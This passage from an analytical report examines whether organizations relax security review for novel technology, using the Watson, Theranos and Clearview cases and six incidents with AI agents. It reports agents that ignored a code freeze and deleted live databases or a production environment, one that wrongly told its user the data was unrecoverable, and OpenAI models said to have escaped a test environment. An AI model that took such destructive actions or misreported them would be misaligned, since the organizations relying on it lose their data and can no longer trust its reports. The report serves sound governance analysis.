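Priority can still delay other products. If FedRAMP could start only one review a month, putting 12 AI services first would delay an ordinary payroll service by a year. FedRAMP's draft dealt with this by limiting how many products could get priority, on the grounds that prioritizing too many would defeat the purpose.

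FedRAMP assesses only whether a cloud service is secure, so an agency that bought an authorized version of the invoice tool would still have to review the permissions it planned to give the tool.

### Allied advice to treat agents as ordinary IT, with extra caution

The guidance that ASD's ACSC and its partners published in May 2026 takes almost the opposite approach to the bank regulators' exclusion, because it keeps agents within organizations' existing security frameworks. The six agencies also think agents need extra limits because the technology and its safeguards are immature. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They say organizations should give agents little autonomy at first and increase it only as evaluation supports it, and that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.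 They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task could be eliminated or handled by a safer kind of software.

These agencies treat novelty as a reason to add safeguards while keeping the old ones. They advise that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organizations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and should prioritize resilience, reversible actions and risk containment over efficiency. The agencies do treat it as urgent for defenders to put security controls in place as agents spread through critical infrastructure.

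One of the six agencies, the US National Security Agency (NSA), is part of the Department of War. Four months after Hegseth declared slowness the greater risk, the NSA was advising organizations to deploy agents incrementally, starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks. A department official could cite Hegseth's strategy to justify waiving a test or the joint guidance to justify keeping it, but only the strategy is an order.

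The joint guidance is advisory, and its strictest recommendation may be hard to follow. Payments and staff email are sensitive, so a company that took the recommendation literally would probably reject the invoice tool under either name. Many companies already use agents for such work and might find the more specific advice easier to adopt, such as requiring a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) nevertheless repeated the strictest recommendation to individuals in August, after an agent completed a user's request by removing another customer from a waiting list.

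## Case reports of earlier technologies that bypassed review

Official rules show which checks an organization may set aside, while case reports can show which ones it did set aside, who decided, and what reason they gave. The best-documented case in this section involves IBM's Watson, an earlier AI system that became famous by winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

### MD Anderson's Watson project

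In June 2012, the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center signed a contract with IBM to develop the Oncology Expert Advisor. The system was supposed to read patients' records and the medical literature, then suggest treatments and clinical trials. Texas Medical Center's *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight* (2014) likened the project to the first moon landing and described it as a way to "change the very foundation of cancer care". *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (McCallion, 2017) reported that after four years and $62.1 million, MD Anderson had not used the system in its clinics or piloted it elsewhere. IBM ended its support in September 2016.

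The University of Texas System, which oversees MD Anderson, audited the project that autumn and published the results in January 2017. IBM had received about $39 million, and most of the rest of the money had gone to the consulting firm PwC. The trade magazine CIO reports that the auditors examined six purchases made without competition, worth $51.4 million in total, and that two lacked the required formal justification. The auditors also found that the project had not followed the required IT governance process. According to Ars Technica, MD Anderson paid invoices whether or not the contractors had provided the services, and it spent donations before receiving them, which left the project $11.59 million short.

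Lynda Chin, the scientist who led the project, disputed much of this in an interview for Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*.

| What the auditors found | Chin's reply |
|---|---|
| The project did not follow IT policies | It was "an innovation research project", and IT leaders attended its weekly meetings |
| MD Anderson paid invoices regardless of delivery | Contractors delivered what they owed, though not exactly as the contract had described it 18 months earlier |
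| Chin signed a change order without authority | It was a mistake, which staff soon noticed and corrected |

The university's chancellor, William McRaven, partly agreed with Chin about the invoices. He wrote that research goals shift, which can make the original contract terms irrelevant. But he added that the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised goals. Chin may therefore be right that the contractors delivered, but a reviewer at the time would have struggled to confirm it.

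### What the board saw

The auditors also found that some fees were just below the level that required approval from the university's governing board, the Board of Regents. Engadget's *Watson cancer research runs into trouble* (2017) describes the payments to IBM this way. A manager might innocently start with a small contract, but several fees just under the limit are harder to explain as chance.

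Board papers suggest that CIO overstates the case when it reports that MD Anderson paid IBM and PwC almost entirely without board approval. Item 54 of the University of Texas System's *Consent Agenda* (2013) asked the board to expand the IBM contract from one group of leukemia patients to five more types of the disease, with a cap of $16.4 million. A year later, the University of Texas System's *Health Affairs Committee* (2014) papers stated that the board had approved this expansion, and requested up to $15 million in donated money for an outside firm to help bring the system to other hospitals. The board's minutes show that it approved that request too (University of Texas System, 2014).

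The two approvals total $31.4 million, about half of what MD Anderson eventually spent. IBM alone received more than twice the 2013 cap. The auditors may have counted approvals differently, for example by requiring a separate one for each of the contract's 12 extensions. Either way, the board had approved a substantial part of the project, so the most serious problem at this stage of review was probably the later spending.

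The papers also give a rough idea of how closely the board looked at Watson. A consent agenda is a list of items that a board normally passes together without discussion, and this one had 57, including cleaning services and a series of football games. The 2014 request was scheduled as a separate item in a committee meeting, for 11 minutes. The next item, a proposal to turn a $3 million loan program into grants, got 13. Eleven minutes is short for a $15 million request, but the timetable gives no sign that the committee planned to rush Watson more than its other business.

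In 2013, the board could have asked who would pay to update Watson if MD Anderson changed its patient records system. That question required no knowledge of AI. Watson depended on those records, and item 53, immediately before the IBM request, explained that MD Anderson would keep its existing system while it looked for a commercial replacement. MD Anderson switched systems in 2016, and nobody updated Watson to read the new one. An IT committee reviewing both projects would have had good reason to ask about the cost of that update.

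### What the audit can't show

The auditors looked only at contracting, purchasing and compliance. They excluded project management and system development, and declined to give an opinion on the science or on how well the system worked. An outside consultant was reviewing those matters. The audit is therefore good evidence that MD Anderson missed checks, but it can't show that this caused the project to fail.

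Medical staff told the auditors that the lung cancer version had been nearly 90% accurate in internal tests, although it needed significant updating before further testing. IBM called the project a success and thought MD Anderson could probably have put it into use. Whether a project passes a purchasing check does not determine whether its software works or whether anyone wants it.

Security reviewers may have kept the system away from other hospitals' patient data while the purchasing checks were failing. In *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, a critical commentary on the project, Dinsmore quotes Chin telling the auditors that compliance and security reviews of the project's cloud database took so long that they prevented pilots with other hospitals. Dinsmore doubts this, since the team had about 30 months to complete the reviews, and suspects that the system failed them. In either case, the reviews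 would have prevented the pilots.

### Novelty or a well-connected sponsor

The clearest link to novelty is Chin's argument that the project was experimental and so didn't belong under IT governance. The rules were ambiguous, but the auditors concluded that the IT department should have overseen the work. According to Ars Technica, Chin also argued that IT leaders had silently agreed with her because they never asked her to follow their policies. Nobody seems to have granted a waiver. The project skipped review because its leader classified it as experimental and the people who could have objected apparently didn't.

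However, "research" and "frontier" are different labels. A hospital might also class a test of old software as research, and genuine research needs flexible goals. Chin's argument would have been less plausible for a routine email connector, but that is partly because the Watson project really was experimental.

A powerful sponsor is at least as good an explanation. Chin, who led the project, was married to MD Anderson's president, Ronald DePinho, one of the officials who recommended the $15 million request. That would have given IT managers and other staff a reason to be careful about objecting, though none of the published findings establishes that it kept anyone quiet.

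Chin's other projects also drew complaints. The Cancer Letter's *Furnituregate* examines the money MD Anderson spent on a new office suite for Chin. Officials put the cost at $547,434 and attributed part of it to laboratory equipment, but the purchase records the newsletter obtained did not mention any. Ars Technica reports that critics had repeatedly accused Chin of benefiting from favouritism, and that a state agency awarded a $20 million grant she was involved with in 2012 without scientific review. These disputes make it harder to attribute the missing checks on Watson to excitement about AI, since such excitement would not explain the spending on furniture, but they don't prove that anyone bent the rules for Watson.

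A donor's $50 million pledge may also have mattered. Dinsmore suggests that it gave the team false confidence that it need not worry about budget approvals. A large gift could have the same effect on a conventional project, such as a new hospital wing. But the technology's promise may have helped attract this gift, so the two explanations are difficult to separate.

### Lapses in ordinary purchases

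MD Anderson's later projects give some idea of how often it missed the same checks for other technology. In the *In-Flight Project Assessment Audit*, completed in August 2018, its internal auditors examined three IT projects at different stages and found that two had not consistently followed the governance process.

MD Anderson also had a partnership with a company developing RayCare, a new information system for radiation treatment. The hospital's policy required IT approval for any project that used more than 80 hours of IT staff time. It had agreed to lend the partnership a project manager for at least a fifth of that person's time, and at eight hours a week, the project would pass the limit in just over ten weeks. A subcommittee told the staff involved that they didn't need approval from the executive IT committee. The auditors attributed this to unclear rules about research and development,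 the same ambiguity that had arisen with Watson.

The other was ChemLine, a project to replace outdated chemistry equipment in the hospital's laboratories. Managers decided that it didn't need further IT approval because the equipment and building budgets would cover the IT costs. Those budgets fell short, and in 2017 the project requested another $1.3 million. The auditors rated the problem high for ChemLine, the more routine project, and medium for RayCare. They also warned that some ways of acquiring systems "may bypass the established governance process", and didn't limit the warning to new or experimental technology.

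Other Texas audits found problems in ordinary purchasing as well:

- In January 2017, the office that had audited the Watson project gave a high-risk rating to purchasing at the university system's own headquarters, in the University of Texas System's *UT System Administration Contracting and Procurement Process* (2017).
- The Texas State Auditor’s Office's *An Audit Report on Selected Contracts at The University of Texas System* (2019) found that the headquarters had followed its procedures for planning and awarding contracts, but had not documented how it would monitor some of them.
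- State financial auditors repeated three findings from their previous audit, including one about purchasing, in the Texas Comptroller's *The University of Texas System*, although the system largely complied with the rules.
- The Texas Comptroller's *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center* (2024) found missing conflict-of-interest disclosures in the hospital's purchases.

A missing disclosure form is much less serious than $51.4 million in purchases without competition, so these audits don't show that the Watson project was ordinary. But they do mean that a lapse in a Texas purchasing file is weak evidence that the technology's novelty caused it. A stronger argument would show that the lapses were worse than those in conventional projects of similar cost with equally powerful backers.

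In October 2016, the threshold for board approval of most MD Anderson contracts also changed to $5 million (University of Texas System, 2020). Under that threshold, the first phase of the IBM work, priced at $2.5 million in the 2013 agenda, would normally not need board approval, whatever the hospital was buying.

### Walgreens and Theranos

In 2010, the pharmacy chain Walgreens was considering a partnership with Theranos, a start-up that said it could run many laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Walgreens hired Kevin Hunter, a laboratory consultant, to help assess the company. According to *Bad Blood* (2018), by the journalist John Carreyrou, Walgreens executives went ahead even though questions about the technology remained unanswered.

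Hunter asked to see Theranos's laboratory, and the company refused. It also refused his proposal to compare its results with those of a conventional hospital laboratory, an ordinary way to check a blood test. He warned Walgreens about both refusals. Theranos later asked Walgreens to leave him out of their calls, and Walgreens agreed. The two companies signed a contract that year. Walgreens began offering the tests in 2013 and ended the partnership in 2016, after inspectors found serious problems at a Theranos laboratory and Theranos voided or corrected tens of thousands of results.

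The review failed at validation. Hunter could advise but could not block the deal, and the executives who wanted it could overrule him. This is closest to a waiver, because people with authority knew that nobody had done the test and went ahead anyway. Lack of expertise doesn't explain this well, since Walgreens was paying for expertise and had been told what to ask.

In Carreyrou's account, the decision came fairly directly from the technology's promise. A Walgreens executive told Hunter that the company couldn't risk a rival, CVS, making a deal with Theranos and the technology turning out to be real. This was also competitive pressure, but the promise created it. If Theranos had been offering standard blood tests at a small discount, losing the deal to CVS would have mattered much less, and Walgreens could have found another supplier.

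Walgreens also had some outside reassurance, because a summary of a meeting between Theranos and scientists at Johns Hopkins University described the technology favourably. The scientists had reviewed Theranos's data but had not tested a device. The Walgreens executives seem to have thought this review covered more than it did, as the physicians did with drug approval.

Theranos also deceived its partners, and a dishonest supplier can get even an ordinary product past a careful review. But Walgreens could have protected itself without detecting the deception by making the deal conditional on a comparison test, which an honest company with a working device should have been able to pass.

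### Free trials of Clearview AI

Police officers often tried Clearview AI without asking for an expert review. The app compares a photograph of a face with billions of images Clearview collected from websites. The company offered free trials directly to officers, so they could start searching without their department buying anything.

BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that employees of more than 1,800 publicly funded US agencies had used or tried the app by February 2020. Leaders at some of those agencies didn't know about it until reporters contacted them. Use of the app bypassed purchasing, and with it the legal and privacy checks that usually follow a purchase request. An officer could decide to use it alone, without overriding a reviewer, much like the city employee who used a free transcription tool.

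In 2021, Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor after finding that some employees had used Clearview without authorization and that the police had not carried out a data protection impact assessment. The assessment was required even for a free trial, but a free trial involved no purchase request, which might have reminded someone to do it.

According to the record, officers' enthusiasm played some role, because the app could identify people whom older police databases could not. This new capability was real and useful to officers with unsolved cases. Free and easy access is still the simpler explanation for the missing review. A free program for sharing case files could have spread the same way and exposed the same photographs.

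Clearview was unusually easy to adopt because it came with its own database. An officer only had to supply a photograph, whereas the invoice tool would be useless, even in a free trial, until someone connected it to the company's systems.

Some police forces began to review new technology more closely, but only after the trials became public and caused a scandal. Canada's privacy commissioner found that the national police, whose staff had used both free and paid accounts, lacked adequate systems for identifying and assessing new ways of collecting personal information. The police agreed to improve these systems and set up a program to vet new investigative technology before officers use it, so in this case novelty led to an additional check.

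### How failures become cases

These three cases became famous because something went wrong. Nobody has a reason to commission a special audit or write a book when a transformative project passes an ordinary review and works as planned, or when a security team rejects it in the first week. Looking only at the famous cases could therefore make novelty seem dangerous even if it had no effect on review.

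Suppose organizations run 100 projects that they call transformative and 1,000 ordinary ones. A fifth of the projects in each group skip review, and half of those fail, leaving 10 failed transformative projects and 100 failed ordinary ones. If investigators publish reports on half of the transformative failures but only 1% of the ordinary ones, there would be five transformative cases and one ordinary case. Five of the six published cases would then involve novelty framing, even though both groups skipped review at the same rate.

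Publicity about the technology makes this imbalance more likely. A hospital that promises to change the foundations of cancer care attracts reporters, who remain interested when the project collapses. ChemLine had its own governance lapse, but few people outside MD Anderson would have heard of it.

Another Watson project offers a partial comparison. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York began a project with IBM similar to MD Anderson's at about the same time, and it led to a product that IBM sold to other hospitals. In 2017, Ars Technica and CIO both presented it as the success that MD Anderson had missed. The health news site STAT later investigated the product and found that it fell well short of IBM's promises. Neither the commercial launch nor the product's later problems show how thoroughly Memorial Sloan Kettering reviewed the project.

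The same problem will affect any collection of incidents with AI agents. Audits are more useful when they choose projects before anyone knows how they will turn out. MD Anderson's 2018 audit came close, since its auditors chose projects that were still in progress or had only recently gone live. But they examined only three, which is too few to estimate a rate. Even if they had picked the three at random, finding lapses in two of them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

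## Incidents with AI agents inside organizations

News reports of AI agents going wrong tend to cover the damage in detail but hardly mention how the agents were approved. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, research by a company that sells controls for data and agents, counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. Any short list is therefore very selective, and it leans towards spectacular failures, as case reports of earlier technologies do. Six incidents from 2025 and 2026 are still useful because the public record includes some information about the agent's permissions, an approval step or what the organization changed afterwards. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) also describes OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into another company, but that was a failure of containment during testing, not of deployment approval.

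### The Replit database

Replit is an online platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin had spent nine days working on a web app with the agent. He built the whole app on Replit and kept its database of executive contacts there, according to a Fast Company article reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* on blogs.ua.es. The agent could therefore change live data while it was still writing the program.

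The agent deleted the database even though Lemkin had tried to set up a review gate. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software, and had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025).

His gate was only a request, which a language model usually follows, but nothing in the system prevented the deletion when the agent didn't. The invoice tool would have the same weakness if its instructions prohibited it from releasing payments but its account in the accounting system allowed it to. A reviewer who read only the instructions would think the risk was under control.

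Lemkin recovered the data manually, although the agent's messages had wrongly indicated that he could not restore an earlier version (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. Replit then began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its system for restoring earlier versions, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Software teams kept test and live data apart long before AI agents existed, so the main fix was an ordinary control that Replit had not applied by default.

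No source in the record gives novelty as the reason for the gap. The Fast Company article comes closest, warning that people who build software this way may overestimate or misunderstand what agents can do. But Lemkin's precautions suggest that he expected mistakes. He also had no security team or change board to bypass, and relied on his own judgment and the vendor's default settings. After the deletion, he asked in a post quoted by The Stack how anyone could use the tool in production if it ignored orders, which a validator would have asked before launch.

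Replit's fix protected only Replit's users. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026). Nobody watching could have stepped in that quickly, so preventing the deletion would have required an approval step beforehand. Three months later, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test one and destroyed it. The agent had unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026).

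### A deleted season of television

The Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show, lost its finished edit weeks before release in autumn 2026. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that someone had given an AI agent access to the production server and that it had deleted the season, according to Tom's Hardware (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). The raw footage survived, but the backup had failed, so the editors had to edit the whole season again.

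TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. That could well be right, since an agent can delete files only if a person or a default setting lets it. If so, the failure was at the security gate. Tom's Hardware infers that the agent's job was to manage files. That might require permission to copy and rename them, but hardly to erase the only finished copy of a season.

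It is unclear whether anyone reviewed the agent before connecting it. The review may have been skipped or made less thorough, or the agent may have passed it. A new video editor with the same permissions could have done the same damage with one careless command. Nothing in TV4's explanation suggests that anyone relaxed a rule because the software was new.

### The stolen Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where businesses keep records of their sales and clients. The connection used OAuth tokens, which let one service access another without the account's password. Anyone who holds a token has the access it grants.

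Attackers stole these tokens and used them to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports that on 9 August the attackers also got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through Drift's email integration.

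The relevant review was each customer's security review of the connection. A reviewer should have asked which records Drift needed, how long the tokens would stay valid and whether anyone would notice a mass export. Tighter limits would have made the tokens less useful to the thieves, though they could not have prevented the theft itself, which happened at the supplier. If a customer had let Drift read only the names and contact details of sales leads, the thieves could not have used that customer's token to copy support messages.

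More than 700 organizations each made this decision separately, and some were presumably more careful than others. Drift's listing on Salesforce's app marketplace may have reassured some of them, much as a state contract reassured the cities that joined it. But a listing can't establish how much of a particular company's data a chat agent should see.

Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and cut all connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day, according to the security company Field Effect. Salesforce disabled every integration with Salesloft's products and removed Drift from its marketplace. Google advised customers to review everything they had connected to Drift and to replace the credentials.

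Novelty has little to do with this incident. The attackers used the tokens directly and did not need Drift's AI, so an ordinary email connector with the same tokens would have exposed the same data. The breach qualifies as an agent incident mainly because the vendor's product was an AI agent, and counting it as one makes agents look more dangerous for a reason unrelated to how they behave.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

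An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers clearer evidence about an approval step, though Amazon disputes how to interpret it. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025. Kiro deleted and recreated the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the newspaper's account in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

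Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default before acting. Amazon described the involvement of AI tools as a coincidence, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

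Both accounts agree that the access was too broad. They are also consistent about the missing approval, since Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff more training. Whether to call this an AI failure is partly a question of blame. The question for novelty framing is whether an engineer deleting the environment by hand would have needed a colleague's approval.

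If AWS normally required a second approval for the same changes made manually, its agents could get around an existing approval requirement, and review was weaker for AI. If not, the requirement was missing for everyone with that role, and Kiro happened to be the tool that exposed the gap. The Financial Times's remark that AWS would normally require a second approval supports the first possibility. Amazon's claim about manual actions supports the second, and so, to some extent, does the fix, because a company has less reason to introduce a rule that already applies to everyone. The published accounts don't settle which is correct.

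Even if agents did escape a check that people faced, the cause may have been old access rules rather than enthusiasm. Software that runs under an engineer's login has that login's permissions, so an organization that wrote its access rules before it had agents could give them too much power without anybody deciding to trust them.

Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* and Futurism. That pressure might lead an engineer to give an agent a job that needed more care. The target resembles the executive signalling that Australian infrastructure operators described, but no published account links it to the missing approval.

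Engadget also mentions a larger AWS outage in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. That outage supports Amazon's argument that tools without AI can do at least as much damage. But Amazon has a commercial reason to make this argument, as GeekWire points out, because it sells agents like Kiro to its cloud customers.

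The Financial Times reported a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. These accounts do not include enough detail to establish what approval the second change should have had.

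### The word "novel" in an Amazon briefing note

Amazon's retail business is the only organization in the six incidents that named newness as part of the problem. Its website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). A briefing note for a meeting about the outages listed "novel GenAI usage" as a contributing factor and described best practices and safeguards for it as not yet fully established, Futurism reports, citing the Financial Times.

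This supports only the narrower claim that some uses of AI were new and had no settled rules. The note doesn't describe anyone setting aside an existing check because AI was exciting. Engineers would have had just as few safeguards if Amazon had called the same tool a "documentation search". Amazon did use novelty framing in a memo, which Roytburg quotes as citing "transformative technology", but the memo was about layoffs.

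The note's account of the cause is also in dispute. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, by its account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake have a broader impact than it should have. If this is right, the AI changed nothing itself, the relevant review step was the approval of the engineer's change, and a colleague's bad advice could have led to the same result.

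The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" before the meeting. That person could have been trying to hide an embarrassing cause or correcting an early guess. Amazon says the newspaper later corrected some of its initial assertions.

Accounts of what Amazon changed also conflict. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. CNBC obtained documents in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store, and Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary tightening. These accounts would be compatible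 if Amazon slowed down all critical changes without singling out AI. A rule for AI-assisted changes alone would be a clear case of novelty making review stricter, but Amazon's denial leaves it uncertain whether there was such a rule.

### Employers' bans on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025. It can read email, manage calendars, organize files and run commands, and users direct it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Because it is free, an employee can install it without a purchase request.

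OpenClaw also gets around the need for an administrator to give it an account, a check that would stop many unapproved agents. It can control a computer's mouse and keyboard, so it may be able to use any account the employee is already logged in to.

Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Meta's director of AI safety described how her installation of OpenClaw began deleting her inbox in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Her expertise in AI safety evidently wasn't enough to prevent a bad setup. It is unclear from the article whether the inbox was for work. The article also reports that many users had left OpenClaw's control panel open to the internet.

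In early February 2026, the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun told employees not to use OpenClaw at work. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reports that Kakao restricted it on the company's network and work devices to protect "information assets". Other companies, including Meta, also banned it, according to *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (OECD, 2026). *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (OECD, 2026) mentions earlier cases of data exposure. Both OECD entries are AI-generated summaries from the same incident database, so they are weak evidence of the companies' exact reasons.

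In March, Chinese authorities sent notices warning government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Some employers also banned it on personal phones that used the company's network, while other notices required approval before use. Several organizations had to report existing installations to their superiors for security checks and possible removal, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

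The instruction to declare existing installations suggests that officials thought some employees had already skipped review. The notices brought review back, and they came closer to a proper one than the Korean bans did because employees could ask for approval or have an installation checked. Kakao's statement mentions no assessment of OpenClaw, although a company may not need a long one to decide that a program with this much access shouldn't run on staff computers.

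Novelty seems to have encouraged both caution and adoption. While China's central government was urging caution, several cities were offering multimillion-yuan subsidies to start-ups that built on OpenClaw, and companies such as Tencent were selling one-click versions. These responses may have differed more because of who would bear the loss than because of how new each party thought the software was. The cities stood to gain from a new industry, while a bank would have to answer for a leak.

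The stated reasons for the restrictions mostly concerned access. OpenClaw can read private data, communicate with the outside and take in untrusted content, and this combination also makes prompt injection dangerous. Remote-control software with the same access would deserve similar treatment, whatever it was called. But a general rule against unapproved software would already cover both, and employers don't usually send a special notice about each program. OpenClaw's sudden fame probably led employers to examine it sooner and more closely. Seo notes that Korean companies had not formally announced a ban on a specific AI tool since the restrictions on DeepSeek a year earlier, so special bans were not a routine response to new AI products.

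A ban can also be the start of a longer review. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, China's industry ministry published security guidelines for OpenClaw through its vulnerability database, and the central bank issued its own warning about AI in finance. Guidelines would be of little use if no one were ever going to allow the software. In Fortune (2026), an expert from the security company Zafran admitted that there was little chance of suppressing users' curiosity about OpenClaw, and the article predicted that large companies would adopt it slowly.

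### What ordinary access rules could have stopped

An ordinary access rule is one an organization could have applied to any software or employee without knowing anything about language models. The table compares the incidents on that basis.

| Incident | Access granted | Review gate, and what happened there | Would an ordinary access rule have prevented it? | Is novelty the recorded reason for weak review? |
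|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A development agent could change live data | Change approval: the user asked for it, but the agent could ignore the request | Yes: keep development tools out of the production database | No |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Tokens opened customers' Salesforce accounts and some mailboxes | Customers' security reviews: results unknown | Partly: narrower tokens would have limited the loss | No |
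| Kiro at AWS, December 2025 | The agent had its operator's permissions | Change approval: no second person had to approve | Yes: require a second approval, or remove the power to delete the environment | No |
| Amazon's retail site, March 2026 | An engineer acted on an AI tool's advice, by Amazon's account | Change approval: unclear | Perhaps not, but a limit on how far one change could spread would have reduced the harm | Partly: a note mentions "novel" uses without settled safeguards |
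| OpenClaw, early 2026 | The agent could use files, email and commands on a user's computer | Security review: some employees apparently skipped it, and employers then imposed bans or approvals | Yes, on work devices, if employers enforced a list of approved software | No: employers cited access risks as reasons to restrict it |
| *The Challenge*, autumn 2026 | The agent could delete files on the production server | Security review: unclear | Yes: no permission to delete finished edits | No |

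An ordinary rule would probably have prevented the harm in four of the six cases, which is a reason not to treat agents as so new that old controls no longer apply. But the right rule is easier to identify after an accident. Someone designing Kiro's permissions in advance would have had to guess which of many powers might cause trouble, and a rule strict enough to block every bad action might also have blocked useful work.

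Ordinary rules were missing, but novelty may not be the reason, since the same organizations may not have applied those rules to their other software either. Only the Kiro reports touch on the comparison with other software, and the two sides disagree about it.

Most of the changes these organizations made afterwards were also ordinary. Replit separated its databases, Amazon required peer review, and Chinese employers required approval before installation. Replit's planning-only mode is more specific to agents. After the damage or a scare, these organizations seem to have decided that agents needed controls that would suit other powerful software too.

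### Delays and refusals before deployment

Some organizations held back an AI product before anything had gone wrong. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the software company CoreView in which two-thirds of organizations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it could expose confidential data. Many of the Australian infrastructure operators had offered employees Copilot as the safer alternative to public chatbots, so some employers may treat it as a safeguard while others delay it as a risk. The survey figure combines delays with cancellations, although a two-week delay to correct file permissions is very different from a refusal.

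OpenAI has also held back its own products. In August 2026, it paused internal activity related to a new model, Astra, because of security concerns, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Halts New Model Rollout Due to Security Worries* (2026). In September, it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model, so its decision is good evidence that a check on a frontier product can end in a refusal.

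But a developer deciding whether to release a model faces a different question from an employer deciding what an agent may do. OpenAI has to consider everything its customers might use the model for, while the reviewer of the invoice tool has to consider one set of permissions. A model that met OpenAI's standard could still be a poor choice for releasing payments on its own.

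## Evidence on which safeguards hold

Most controls that organizations added after incidents with agents were ordinary. Whether a control holds depends largely on what triggers it and who can override it. A review that starts only when somebody writes "AI" on a form depends on that person's choice of words, while one that starts when software tries to open a mailbox happens regardless of how anyone describes the software.

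The table sorts nine safeguards on that basis and grades the evidence for each. "Tested directly" means someone has measured results with AI products, even if only roughly. "Supported by analogy" means the evidence comes from another field, or from accidents that the safeguard would probably have prevented. "Only recommended" means people advise or use the safeguard but haven't measured whether it works.

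| Safeguard | What triggers it | Who can override or escape it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing threshold, used as a security check | A price above the limit | Sellers and buyers, by lowering or splitting the price | Only recommended |
| Separate AI review | Someone recognizing that a product uses AI | Whoever describes the product | Only recommended |
| Access review | A request for data or permissions | Anyone who can grant access alone | Supported by analogy with past incidents |
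| Technical limits on access | Software trying to connect or act | Administrators | Supported by analogy, plus one vendor's test on chatbots |
| Vendor disclosure form | A purchase or a vendor's application | The vendor, by answering vaguely | Tested directly, for content only |
| Independent risk officer | A risk that the officer notices | The chief executive or the board | Supported by analogy with banks, with conflicting results |
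| Approved AI tools | The employer providing one | Any employee | Tested directly, but poorly |
| Outside approval of changes | A change to a live system | Senior managers | Analogy with software delivery, mostly unfavourable |
| Waiver with an owner and an expiry date | A decision to set a check aside | Whoever can renew it | Only recommended |

### Routing the invoice tool by price, label or access

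A company whose security team can't examine every request needs a rule for choosing which ones the team sees. It could send the team anything that costs more than $10,000 a year, anything the requester describes as AI, or anything that needs to read staff email or enter payments.

| Request | Reviewed under the price rule? | Under the label rule? | Under the access rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice tool as a "frontier AI agent", $300 a month | No | Yes | Yes |
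| Invoice tool as an "email connector", $300 a month | No | No | Yes |
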